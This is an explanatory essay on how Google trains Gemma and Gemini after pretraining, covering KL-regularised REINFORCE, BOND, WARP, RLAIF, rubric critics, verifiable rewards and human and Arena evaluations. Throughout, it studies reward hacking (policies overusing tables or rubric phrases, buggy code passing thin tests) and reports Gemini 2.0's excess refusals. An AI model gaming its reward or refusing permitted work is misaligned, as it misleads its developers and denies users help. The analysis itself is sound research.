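In REINFORCE, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm moves the policy's parameters in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) points towards parameters that make answer y more likely. R is the answer's reward, and b is a baseline, such as the reward of another answer to the same prompt. If two answers receive rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, and each serves as the other's baseline, the algorithm makes the first more likely and the second less likely, both with a weight of 0.8.

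According to *Gemma*, Google added a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised fine-tuned model. A common way to apply such a penalty is to subtract β · log(π/π_ref) from each answer's score, where π and π_ref are the answer's probabilities under the model being trained and the fine-tuned model. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 2 and has become 20 times as likely gets 2 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.7.

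The developer has to choose β before training. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) tried four values from 0.001 to 1 on Gemma 7B and found that REINFORCE was quite sensitive to the choice. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference model but lowered the reward it reached.

### Imitating the best of N answers

BOND (best-of-N distillation) trains the policy to write, in one attempt, the kind of answer that best-of-N sampling would have picked, so the model doesn't have to generate N answers for each reply.

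Sessa and colleagues first worked out how often best-of-N sampling returns each answer. Let p(y) be the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores no higher than y. If the model hardly ever writes the same text twice, then

π_BoN(y) ≈ N · π_ref(y) · p(y)^(N−1)

There are N draws that could produce y, and the other N − 1 answers must all score no higher. The exact formula replaces the first N with a factor between 1 and N that accounts for repeated answers. For N = 16, the approximation gives:

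| Answer's rank for its prompt | Change in its probability |
|---|---|
| Median | divided by about 2,000 |
| Better than 90% | multiplied by 3.3 |
| Better than 99% | multiplied by 13.8 |
| Best | multiplied by 16 |

The same distribution solves the ordinary RLHF objective if the reward is log p(y) and β is 1/(N − 1), again ignoring repeats. Choosing N = 16 is like choosing β = 0.067, but with a reward that depends only on rank. If a neat table already makes an answer score highest, it doesn't matter whether the reward model overrates it by 5 points or 50. Because of the logarithm, the policy gains most by avoiding bad answers. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds only 0.1.

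Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make reward hacking less likely, but they didn't test this. Ranks would also remove the problem that Razin and colleagues described, in which a model learns slowly because the reward model's scores lie close together. But ranks discard information about how close the scores are. Two explanations that differ only in whether they use "tiny" or "small" get different ranks even if their scores differ by a meaningless 0.001.

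### Two ways to miss the target

Training the policy to imitate the best-of-N distribution requires a measure of how much the two differ. KL divergence is one such measure, and its value depends on its direction. Forward KL, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), is large when the policy rarely gives answers that best-of-N sampling often gives. Backward KL, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), is large when the policy often gives answers that best-of-N sampling almost never gives.

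Suppose best-of-N sampling explains the blue sky with an analogy half the time and in technical terms the other half, and returns a garbled answer once in 10,000 tries. Two imperfect policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the analogy | infinite | 0.69 |
| 40% analogy, 40% technical, 20% garbled | 0.22 | 1.34 |

BOND minimises a weighted average of the forward and backward KL, called the Jeffreys divergence, because each has a weakness when used alone. A policy trained only on the forward KL can cover all the good answers but still write some nonsense, while the backward KL alone can lead it to repeat a single safe kind of answer. The forward part amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers, and the backward part is a REINFORCE-style update that uses the rank-based reward.

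Sessa and colleagues tested this on news summaries with N = 8. Weighting the forward and backward KL equally reduced both divergences and raised the summaries' ranks about as much as using the backward KL alone. Using the forward KL alone raised the ranks less.

### Best of two, repeated

Imitating best-of-N takes a lot of compute when N is large, because the forward part needs N samples for each winner. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeatedly imitating best-of-N with a small N. The best of two answers from a best-of-2 policy has the same distribution as the best of four from the original model, so ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024.

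J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, uses three answers to each prompt, one from the policy and two from a reference model that follows the policy. It fine-tunes the policy on the better of the two reference answers. It also gives the policy's answer a reward of −log 16 (about −2.8) if that answer scores below both reference answers, and 0 otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is log 0.5 (about −0.69), the ideal reward for that rank.

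In tests on Gemma 7B, J-BOND's reward kept rising while its KL divergence from the original model grew steadily. It achieved a higher reward for a given divergence than REINFORCE did with any of the four values of β tested. When J-BOND's reference model was a moving average of the policy's parameters, the reward rose as fast as when the reference model copied those parameters every 50 steps, but the policy stayed much closer to its starting point.

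These comparisons measure success by the score the policy was trained to raise, so they can't distinguish better answers from reward hacking. Google evidently found the results good enough to use, since Sessa and colleagues report that it trained Gemma 1.1 with J-BOND. *Gemma 2* describes its algorithm as similar to the one used for Gemma 1.1.

### Averaging policies

*WARM* averages reward models. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, apply the same idea to policies in three stages:

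1. Train several policies separately with REINFORCE, each with a KL penalty towards a moving average of its own parameters.
2. Merge the trained policies into one.
3. Move the merged policy part of the way back towards the model they all started from.

The result becomes the starting model for another round.

In the first stage, every training step mixes 1% of the policy's current parameters into the average. If the policy moves at a steady pace, the average trails it by about 100 steps. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives an approximation in which, over short distances, the pull of a KL penalty is proportional to the gap between the policy's parameters and the reference's. A fixed reference therefore pulls harder the further the policy has gone, while a moving average pulls only in proportion to the policy's recent speed, which slows the policy without limiting how far it can eventually go.

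Ramé and colleagues compared a fixed reference with a moving average on Gemma 7B. With a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. With no penalty, the reward rose sharply, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps and the researchers stopped the run. By comparison, choosing the best of 1,024 answers gives a divergence of at most 5.9. They attribute most of the reward gain in that run to reward hacking. The moving average avoided both the plateau and the runaway divergence, and the policy earned more reward for a given divergence.

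The second stage uses a special kind of average. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that two training runs made to the starting parameters, and let Ω be the angle between them. Spherical interpolation gives

θ_start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂

where λ sets the share of the second policy. Ramé and colleagues found that the changes are almost at right angles, even when the runs differ only in the order of the prompts. If the changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an ordinary average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 0.71, so merging undoes part of the training. Spherical interpolation with λ = 0.5 gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a length of 1. The merged policy earned a higher reward than either original, at the cost of slightly more KL divergence. Ordinary averaging reduced the divergence but did less for the reward.

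The third stage typically keeps only 30% of the merged change. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the parameters, so keeping 30% of the change keeps about 9% of the divergence. If the reward grows in proportion to the change, 30% of the gain remains, which is more than three times as much gain per unit of divergence as the full change gives. Large changes won't follow this rule exactly, but Ramé and colleagues also found that keeping less of the change reduced the divergence proportionally more than the reward.

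They repeated the procedure for five rounds, and the trade-off between reward and divergence improved each time, though by less in the later rounds. The first three rounds alone took a total of 46,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for their standard single run.

For Gemma 2, Google had already averaged policies from runs with different training settings. *Gemma 2* doesn't mention a moving reference or a return towards the starting model, so the procedure may have been much simpler than WARP.

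### Learning from a larger model

Gemma 3's post-training also included distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher model. The teacher gives a probability to each possible next token, and the smaller student learns to match those probabilities. A 500-token answer gives the student 500 sets of probabilities to learn from, whereas a reward model usually gives it a single number for the whole answer.

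For Gemma 2, Google had the student model write some of the answers and trained it on the teacher model's probabilities for them. This corrects mistakes that the student makes but that may never occur in the teacher's own writing. The Gemma 3 report cites one of the same papers on this technique, so Google probably used the technique again.

Distillation may also pass on human preferences indirectly. Google doesn't identify the teacher or say how it was trained, so this is an inference. But if the teacher went through RLHF, as Gemini 1.0 did, its probabilities reflect what raters liked. Gemma could then learn, for example, to put the answer before the explanation, even if no rater had compared two of Gemma's answers on that point.

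*Ministral 3* (2026), a paper from the French AI developer Mistral, reports some evidence that fits this. Mistral compared two versions of its Mistral Medium 3 model as teachers, one trained only with supervised fine-tuning and one also trained on human preferences. The second was always a substantially better teacher. This doesn't prove that the preferences themselves passed to the student, since preference training could have improved the teacher in other ways.

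Distillation would pass on the teacher's flaws in the same way. Suppose the teacher learned to put half its answers in lists because its reward model overrated them. The student would copy the lists even though it was never trained against that reward model. If reinforcement learning then used the distilled student as its reference, the policy would start with zero KL divergence from a model that already overused lists, and the KL penalty would discourage it from unlearning them.

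### What restrains reward hacking

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference restrains reward hacking, and *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses one for that reason. BOND with a fixed N has a similar limit, because no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was before training, even if the reward model scores it far too highly.

Repeating BOND removes that limit, because each round doubles the effective N. Sessa and colleagues say an advantage of J-BOND is that developers don't have to commit to one level of regularisation, but they also warn that too large an N eventually causes over-optimisation. Developers still have to decide when to stop, and they can't tell when from the reward.

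In WARP, only the third stage pulls the policy back towards where it started. The first two mainly help the policy earn more reward, which is useful as long as the reward is accurate. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model is accurate only when the policy stays close to the fine-tuned model. Merging might cancel habits that one run picked up by chance, but if the reward model scores tables too highly, every policy trained against it can learn to use them, and the merged policy will too.

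They therefore also compared their policies' answers with those of three Mistral models. Each comparison scores 1.5 if the policy's answer is much better, 1 if it is better, 0.5 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, and the matching negative number for a loss.

| Policy (Gemma 7B) | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 release | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
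| REINFORCE with a moving reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The gain from WARP is real but modest. Against Mixtral, round 3's lead over REINFORCE is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the comparisons from a tie to "slightly better". WARP also beat Gemma 1.1 on standard tests, including GSM8K's school maths problems (66.8% against 55.6%), so the extra training hadn't damaged the model's general abilities.

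After round 3, these scores stopped improving, although the trade-off between reward and divergence kept improving. This could be mild over-optimisation, but the differences are small enough to be noise. In the first two rows, Gemma 1.1, trained with J-BOND, did no better than plain REINFORCE with a moving reference. The moving reference may therefore account for much of J-BOND's benefit, although the two runs may have used different data and reward models.

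Comparisons like these use a judgement other than the reward, so they can reveal errors that the training algorithm can't. For the first Gemma models, Google similarly had a large model compare the policy's answers with a baseline's, and used the results to tune the training settings and reduce reward hacking.

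## Rewards that do not come from human raters

The large model that compared Gemma's answers with a baseline's did work that human raters could have done more slowly. Google has used language models for this kind of work since Gemini 1.0. For Gemma 3, it also reports rewards that a program computes by running code or checking a final answer, which involves no judgement.

### Written policies and automatic judges

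For Gemini 1.0, a language model helped produce the safety demonstrations. *Gemini* describes the method as loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique in which a model revises answers according to written principles. Google put versions of its content policies into the prompt as "constitutions", and the model used them to revise answers to harm-inducing queries and to choose between candidate answers. The constitutions varied by type of query, and those for elections and other sensitive controversies encouraged the model to stay neutral.

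The answer chosen from the candidates became an example for supervised fine-tuning, although choosing between candidates resembles a rater's comparison. Google collected the safety preferences for its reward model separately.

Google wanted to respond quickly to each new kind of harmful query with a fix that also worked on variations. It found it worthwhile to have models reason step by step about written policies instead of learning only from individual examples. For example, a model that has seen 20 refusals to invent medical studies might still invent an engineering study, but reasoning from a rule against fabricated evidence would give it a better chance of recognising that both requests break the rule.

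For the first Gemma models, Google used a larger, more capable model as a judge. The model under test and a baseline model each answered the same held-out prompts. Google shuffled the two answers, and the judge chose between them. Separate sets of prompts tested abilities such as instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. The judge reasoned before choosing and used constitutions and rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria.

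According to *Gemma*, these comparisons determined the mixture of data for supervised fine-tuning. Google made its comparisons during reinforcement learning in a similar way.

The judge could expose reward hacking because the policy wasn't trained on its verdicts. Suppose Google tries ten values of the KL penalty, and the reward model gives its highest score to the run with the weakest penalty, where the policy learned to put a table in every answer. If the judge rates another run higher, Google can use that one. A judge that also overrates tables would miss the problem, but picking one of ten runs exploits the judge's errors far less than training on thousands of its scores would.

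### A language model in place of the raters

In September 2023, a few months before the first Gemini report, Google researchers tested whether a language model could replace human raters altogether. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) compared ordinary RLHF with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the preference labels.

The researchers used pairs of answers that people had already compared, covering Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For RLAIF, PaLM 2 Large labelled the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each. The policies and reward models all started from the smallest version of PaLM 2.

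To get a label, the researchers asked the labeller which of two answers was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". The order of the answers affected the result, especially with smaller labellers, so they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the probabilities. If the labeller gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 55%.

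Asking the labeller to explain its reasoning first made it agree with human choices more often on every task. Detailed rating instructions improved agreement on only some tasks.

Human evaluators then ranked the finished policies' answers:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to supervised fine-tuning | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to supervised fine-tuning | 73% | 64% |
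| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant. Both policies wrote longer answers than the fine-tuned model, but they still beat it after the researchers controlled for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method gave a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged each answer on its own and rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for supervised fine-tuning. The measure does not include helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request could score 100%.

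Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. In this version, direct RLAIF, a language model grades each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The score is the average of the ten grades, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each:

s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

If the model gives a 20% chance to a grade of 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 7.1. Another answer whose most likely grade is also 7 might score 6.8, so the policy still learns which answer is better. The researchers then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

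Evaluators preferred direct RLAIF to supervised fine-tuning for 74% of summaries and 66% of helpful dialogues, even though the grader was the smallest PaLM 2 model. The grader wasn't trained on the starting policy's answers, so it doesn't become outdated as the policy changes, but it can still misjudge a new kind of answer.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They found no benefit from combining the two, though they thought other methods of combining them might work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* describes later work by Xia and colleagues (2026) on correcting plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data. The review adds that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

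### Running code and checking answers

Researchers call a reward verifiable when a program can check the answer to the task. Gemma 3's rewards for code and maths are verifiable.

Google DeepMind reports that the 27-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 55.6% in Gemma 2 to 89.0% in Gemma 3. Its score on the coding test LiveCodeBench rose from 20.4% to 29.7%. Google also changed the initial training and the distillation, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of the improvement came from the new rewards.

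Google doesn't describe how it turned test results into rewards, but other developers have published their formulas. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for a program is the share of tests it passes, plus a bonus of 2 if it passes them all. With five tests, a program that passes four gets 0.8 and one that passes all five gets 3.

That paper used at most five tests per problem, so an incorrect program could pass them all. If a program fails on 10% of possible inputs and the tests are a random sample, it has a 59% chance of passing all five. With 50 tests, the chance would be about 0.5%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal that a program is unreadable or deletes a file it shouldn't.

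Checking a maths answer seems simpler, but the developer still has to decide what a wrong answer is worth. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses these rewards, among others:

| Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Exactly right | 3.0 |
| Right after removing stray spaces | 1.5 |
| Within 10% | 0.9 |
| Within 20% | 0.5 |
| Wrong | −1.5 |
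| Missing or unreadable | −2.5 |

Under this scheme, a policy that writes "I don't know" loses one more point than a policy that guesses wrongly, and a rough estimate can earn a positive reward. This could help a weak model get started, but it also teaches the model to guess. By contrast, Google included examples of hedging and refusal in Gemma 3's fine-tuning data to reduce made-up answers.

Gemini's ability to reason at length before answering also depends on rewards for correct results. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk by Jack Rae of Google DeepMind, Gemini receives positive or negative rewards depending on whether it solves a task correctly. Developers don't have to prescribe each step of the reasoning. But reasoning with two mistakes that cancel out can receive the same reward as a sound argument.

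### The reward model and critic of Gemini 2.5

*Gemini 2.5* gives Google's fullest account of a mixed reward in its safety section, which describes "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback". The reward combines scores from the Data Reward Model, which is trained on human preferences, with grades from a critic, a model prompted to grade answers against predefined rubrics. This critic is different from the value function, which researchers often call a "critic" in reinforcement learning.

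To train the Data Reward Model, Google takes prompts from conversations between people and models or between two models. It generates a representative sample of answers, and people give feedback on them, often by comparing several answers to the same prompt.

The critic doesn't need comparisons from raters, so Google can change what it rewards much faster. Suppose Google decides that answers about chest pain should say when to call an ambulance. It can add a line to the critic's rubric, whereas with the reward model alone it would have to collect comparisons in which raters preferred answers with that advice. Google says it can refine the rubric offline, which presumably means outside a training run, for example by grading stored answers again.

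Google describes the procedure under safety, but uses it both to prevent policy violations and to make the model helpful. Google also runs evaluations continuously during training to monitor safety and other qualities.

In the general section on post-training, Google describes a focus on verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards". A generative reward model usually writes its judgement as text instead of producing only a number. The critic seems to fit this description, but Google doesn't say whether it counts as one. Google also put more computation into reinforcement learning and trained on tasks that require several actions or tool use. It credits Gemini 2.5's gains to all these changes together.

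### When the critic is wrong

Google's safety evaluations give some idea of how often an automatic judge makes mistakes. When Google reviewed the answers counted against its models in Gemini 2.5's automated tests, it found that the overwhelming majority were either false positives or not egregious.

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If 2% of answers break a policy, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it will flag 1.8% of all answers correctly and 4.9% wrongly. About 73% of its flags will be mistakes.

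A critic that made such mistakes during training would penalise harmless answers, and the policy could avoid the penalty by refusing more often. The Gemini 2.0 models did refuse too often, though Google doesn't say that the critic caused this. They were substantially safer than Gemini 1.5, but 2.0 Flash scored 13.2% lower than 1.5 Flash on helpfulness and instruction following. Google then worked on reducing unnecessary refusals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.6% higher than 1.5 Flash.

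The opposite error, approving a bad answer, is more dangerous during reinforcement learning because the policy will produce more such answers, as it did with the four judges in the *Meta-Evaluation* experiment. Those judges only classified solutions as right or wrong. A rubric makes the critic's task more specific, but the policy can also learn to produce particular phrases that the rubric rewards. If the rubric rewards advice on when to call an ambulance, the policy may add that advice to answers about mild sunburn.

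Google also uses automatic judges to reward models that attack Gemini. In its automated red teaming, Gemini models write prompts meant to draw out unsafe or unhelpful answers, and other Gemini models score the results. The attackers use these scores to improve their prompts. This produces thousands of informative examples an hour, some of which Google uses to create training sets. A prompt that merely confuses the judge can also score highly, so judging errors could carry over into later training.

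Google DeepMind continued to use human and critic feedback for Gemini 3 Pro. The model card lists this feedback as a safety mitigation but does not explain how it works. In the card, Google DeepMind also says it is refining its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives.

### One prompt with three signals

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that finds the median of a list of numbers, with an explanation for a beginner. The median of an odd number of values is the middle one, and the median of an even number is the average of the two in the middle. The policy writes three answers:

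- The plain answer is correct and explains each step in simple words.
- The polished answer has a friendly explanation and a neat table, but its code always returns a single value from the list. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5.
- The short answer returns the right median but barely explains the code, which also rearranges the user's original list.

A reward model scores how much raters would like each answer. A critic checks four criteria: whether the method is right, whether the code leaves the original list alone, whether the answer explains each step, and whether a beginner could follow the wording. A program also runs five tests, one of which uses a list with an even number of values. With invented preference scores, the result might be:

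| Answer | Preference score | Criteria met | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Polished | 2.0 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Short | 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 |

The reward model ranks the polished answer first because it learned from comparisons in which few raters ran the code, so more comparisons from the same raters wouldn't help.

The critic finds both coding errors here, but it grades by reading the answer. If the polished answer claimed to work "for lists of any length", a weaker critic might accept that claim. A critic can also miss anything the rubric leaves out, such as what the function should do with an empty list.

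The tests catch the wrong median no matter how confident the explanation sounds. But they check only the returned value, so they miss the rearranged list and the poor explanation. If all five lists had an odd number of values, the polished answer would pass every test.

### How the signals might be combined

The three signals rank the answers differently, so the answer the policy learns to write depends on how they are combined. The next table shows three ways to combine the test results with the sum of the preference score and the share of criteria met.

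| Use of the tests | Plain | Polished | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the share passed | 3.0 | 3.55 | 2.0 |
| Add the share passed, plus 2 for passing all | 5.0 | 3.55 | 4.0 |
| Give no reward unless all tests pass | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the rewards are simply added, the polished answer ranks first despite its bug. A bonus for passing every test puts the plain answer first, and so does blocking the other rewards after a failed test. But if the tests include no list with an even number of values, the polished answer ranks first under all three rules. Giving the existing tests more weight wouldn't change this, but giving the critic's criteria enough weight would put the plain answer first.

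*From Intent to Execution* (2025) uses a blocking rule for a model that writes code for 3D designs. If the code doesn't run, the model gets no credit for the design's shape. Requiring code to run is a weaker condition than requiring it to pass every test, and the polished answer would meet it.

A plain sum of rewards still weights them, because each reward has its own point scale. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) uses such a sum, with 2 points for a correct maths answer and 1 for perfect formatting. For code, passing all the tests is worth 2 points, and a brevity reward starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.002 with each line. If there are 20 tests, passing one more adds 0.1, the same as cutting a 100-line program to 50 lines. The policy therefore gains nothing from writing 50 extra lines to pass one more test by handling a rare case correctly.

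Google has not published this detail for its own models. The Gemma 3 report mentions "a variety of reward functions" but not their weights, and the Gemini 2.5 report describes the reward only as a combination of the two sources. Neither report states whether a failed test or a safety violation can block the other rewards, or whether the mixture changes with the type of prompt. The mixture probably does change, since a request for a poem has no code to run. For a coding question, a preference score might decide between two programs that both pass the tests, or it might outweigh a failed test, as it does for the polished answer above.

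## What human evaluations show about the results

Reward hacking can raise the reward without improving the answers, so Google also asks people to compare finished models. These ratings are used to evaluate the models, while the ratings in Google's preference data are used to train them.

*Gemini* describes three kinds of human evaluation. In blind side-by-side comparisons, raters see two models' answers to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote each. For certain capabilities, they rate single answers instead. Google also runs online tests.

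New ratings can reveal errors that the training ratings missed, but only if the new raters work differently, for example with more time to check facts. Google doesn't say whether the training and evaluation ratings come from the same vendors or follow the same instructions.

### How the SxS score works

Google reports many of its comparisons as a side-by-side (SxS) score. The score is the average of the ratings, each converted to a number between −1.5 and 1.5 that is positive if the rater preferred model A and negative if they preferred model B.

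Google doesn't give the values between the two ends, so the next table assumes steps of 0.5, which Ramé and colleagues used when they compared WARP with Mistral's models. It shows two invented sets of 100 ratings.

| Rating | Assumed value | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 1.5 | 10 | 25 |
| A better | 1.0 | 20 | 0 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| About the same | 0 | 20 | 40 |
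| B slightly better | −0.5 | 15 | 35 |
| B better | −1.0 | 10 | 0 |
| B much better | −1.5 | 5 | 0 |
| SxS score | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the first set, raters prefer A 50 times and B 30 times. In the second, they prefer B 35 times and A 25 times, but A gets the same score as in the first set because it wins by much larger margins. An SxS score alone therefore doesn't give a win rate.

To measure whether an answer is good enough, not just preferred to another, Google had raters check single answers to complex prompts against a list of each prompt's instructions. Gemini Advanced, running the Ultra model, followed 87.4% of the individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 54.1% of the prompts.

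### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning alone

*Gemini* isolates the effect of RLHF in one side-by-side comparison between two versions of a Gemini Apps Pro model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone and the other with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The version with RLHF scored +0.223 ± 0.06 on image-understanding tasks. Because the rating scale has steps of 0.5, that score is equivalent to moving about 45% of the comparisons from a tie to "slightly better".

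Google doesn't define the 0.06 margin. If it is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.34, and if it is already a 95% margin, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.28. Either way, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ratings varied as much as the first set above, Google would have needed about 190 independent ratings to get a standard error of 0.06, or about 730 to get a 95% margin of that size.

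This is good evidence that RLHF helped, but only for one model and one kind of task. The comparison also tests the whole stage at once, including the preference data, the reward model and the learning algorithm, so it can't show how much a better reward model would add. The version with RLHF had also had more training. Further training on good answers without RLHF, for example on the answers raters preferred, might have produced some of the same gain.

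Google also reports that RLHF improves on supervised fine-tuning in general, and *Gemma* reports that both stages matter for human preference. Google gives no figures for either claim.

### Gains over Bard

Google also compared Gemini Pro with an earlier version of Bard. Raters preferred the new model in all five languages tested:

| Language | SxS score |
|---|---|
| German | +0.10 |
| Latin American Spanish | +0.12 |
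| Italian | +0.13 |
| Japanese | +0.14 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | +0.17 |

On coding prompts, Gemini Pro scored +0.19 ± 0.03 against the Bard of September 2023.

These results are much weaker evidence about human feedback, because the older Bard used both a different base model, PaLM 2, and an older post-training recipe. Gemini Pro also did better on automatic tests of coding and reasoning in all five languages, so raters may often have preferred its answers because they were right. The base model can matter a lot. When Google compared two Gemini models on coding, the larger Ultra scored +0.13 ± 0.02 against Pro, though their post-training may also have differed.

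The gains over Bard are smaller than the +0.223 for RLHF, but the prompts were different, so this doesn't mean that RLHF contributes more than a new base model. If most of the prompts are easy and both models answer them well, raters will notice little difference on those, and even a large improvement on the rest will give a small average gain.

### Gemma against Mistral 7B

For the first Gemma models, Google reported win rates against the open model Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct. Raters compared the models' answers on about 1,000 instruction-following prompts, including creative writing and coding, and about 400 basic safety prompts. Google counted each tie as half a win.

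| Model | Instruction prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 2B | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 45.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemma 1.0 7B | 51.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 61.2% | 63.5% |

The win rate depends somewhat on how ties are counted. On the instruction prompts, Gemma 1.1 7B won 52.2% of comparisons, tied 18.1% and lost 29.8%. If Google had left out the ties, the model's win rate would have been about 64%.

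The 95% interval for that model runs from 59.3% to 63%. An interval this narrow requires about 2,100 independent ratings, so Google probably collected about two per prompt. Two ratings of the same pair of answers aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

Gemma and Mistral differ in their initial training as well as their feedback, so the rows for Gemma 1.0 and 1.1 come closer to a test of post-training. *Gemma* describes only one round of initial training, and Google switched from REINFORCE to BOND between the two versions. The 7B model's win rate against Mistral on instruction prompts rose by 9.5 percentage points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies that version 1.1 would beat version 1.0 about 60% of the time. Google may also have changed the data or the reward model, so the increase may not be due to BOND alone.

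The 2B model lost to Mistral at following instructions but won on safety, even though it is much smaller. A small model can learn to decline a dangerous request more easily than to write a good program, so safety training can plausibly make up for its smaller size.

### Gemma's scores on Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website where anyone can enter a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors vote for the better answer, and the site uses these votes to rank the models. Arena is a useful check on Google's own tests because Google doesn't choose the prompts or hire the voters.

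The scores come from the same Bradley-Terry model that turns preferences into rewards, only on a different scale. The predicted chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's score minus B's. One point on the reward scale used earlier equals about 174 Arena points.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives Arena's text scores for 19 June 2026. Gemma 4 31B had 1451 ± 8 and Gemma 3 27B had 1366 ± 4. The 85-point gap implies that Gemma 4 would beat Gemma 3 about 62% of the time, or between 61% and 63% if the two margins of error are independent.

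Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd, but the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 1508 and would be expected to beat it only 58% of the time. Gemma 4 also scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters.

The gain over Gemma 3 can't be credited to reward modeling, because Google also trained new base models with a different architecture and added a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. On AIME 2026, a maths competition, Gemma 4 31B scored 89.2% without tools and Gemma 3 27B scored 20.8%. Voters who ask maths questions may prefer Gemma 4 because its answers are more often correct. To isolate the effect of reward modeling, Google would have to compare two versions of Gemma 4 that differ only in their reward model, and it reports no such test.

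Arena's voters can also make the same mistakes as rushed raters. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, and that long tasks with real consequences need other tests. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla engineer, became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the rest but did worse when he used it himself. One person's experience is weak evidence against thousands of votes, though he may have given the models harder tasks than most voters do.

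### Private testing

The most detailed criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who studied 2 million comparisons involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes with Google and has its own models on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. It also found that some developers received much more data than others.

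| Measure | Google | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Private versions tested, January to March 2025 | 10 | Meta: 27 |
| Estimated share of all Arena data | 19.2% | OpenAI: 20.4%; 83 open-weight models together: 29.7% |
| Largest share of one day's comparisons for a single model | 34% | OpenAI: 34%; Reka: 3.3% |

Picking the best of several versions is a form of best-of-N sampling, applied to models instead of answers. If the versions are equally good, the highest score is probably due to chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

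LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference was within the margins of error. It estimated that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that new votes then remove the advantage. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes, a score has a random error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. With the ten versions Google tested, the best would score about 10 points too high, which would raise its expected win rate against an equal model from 50% to 51.4%.

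Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

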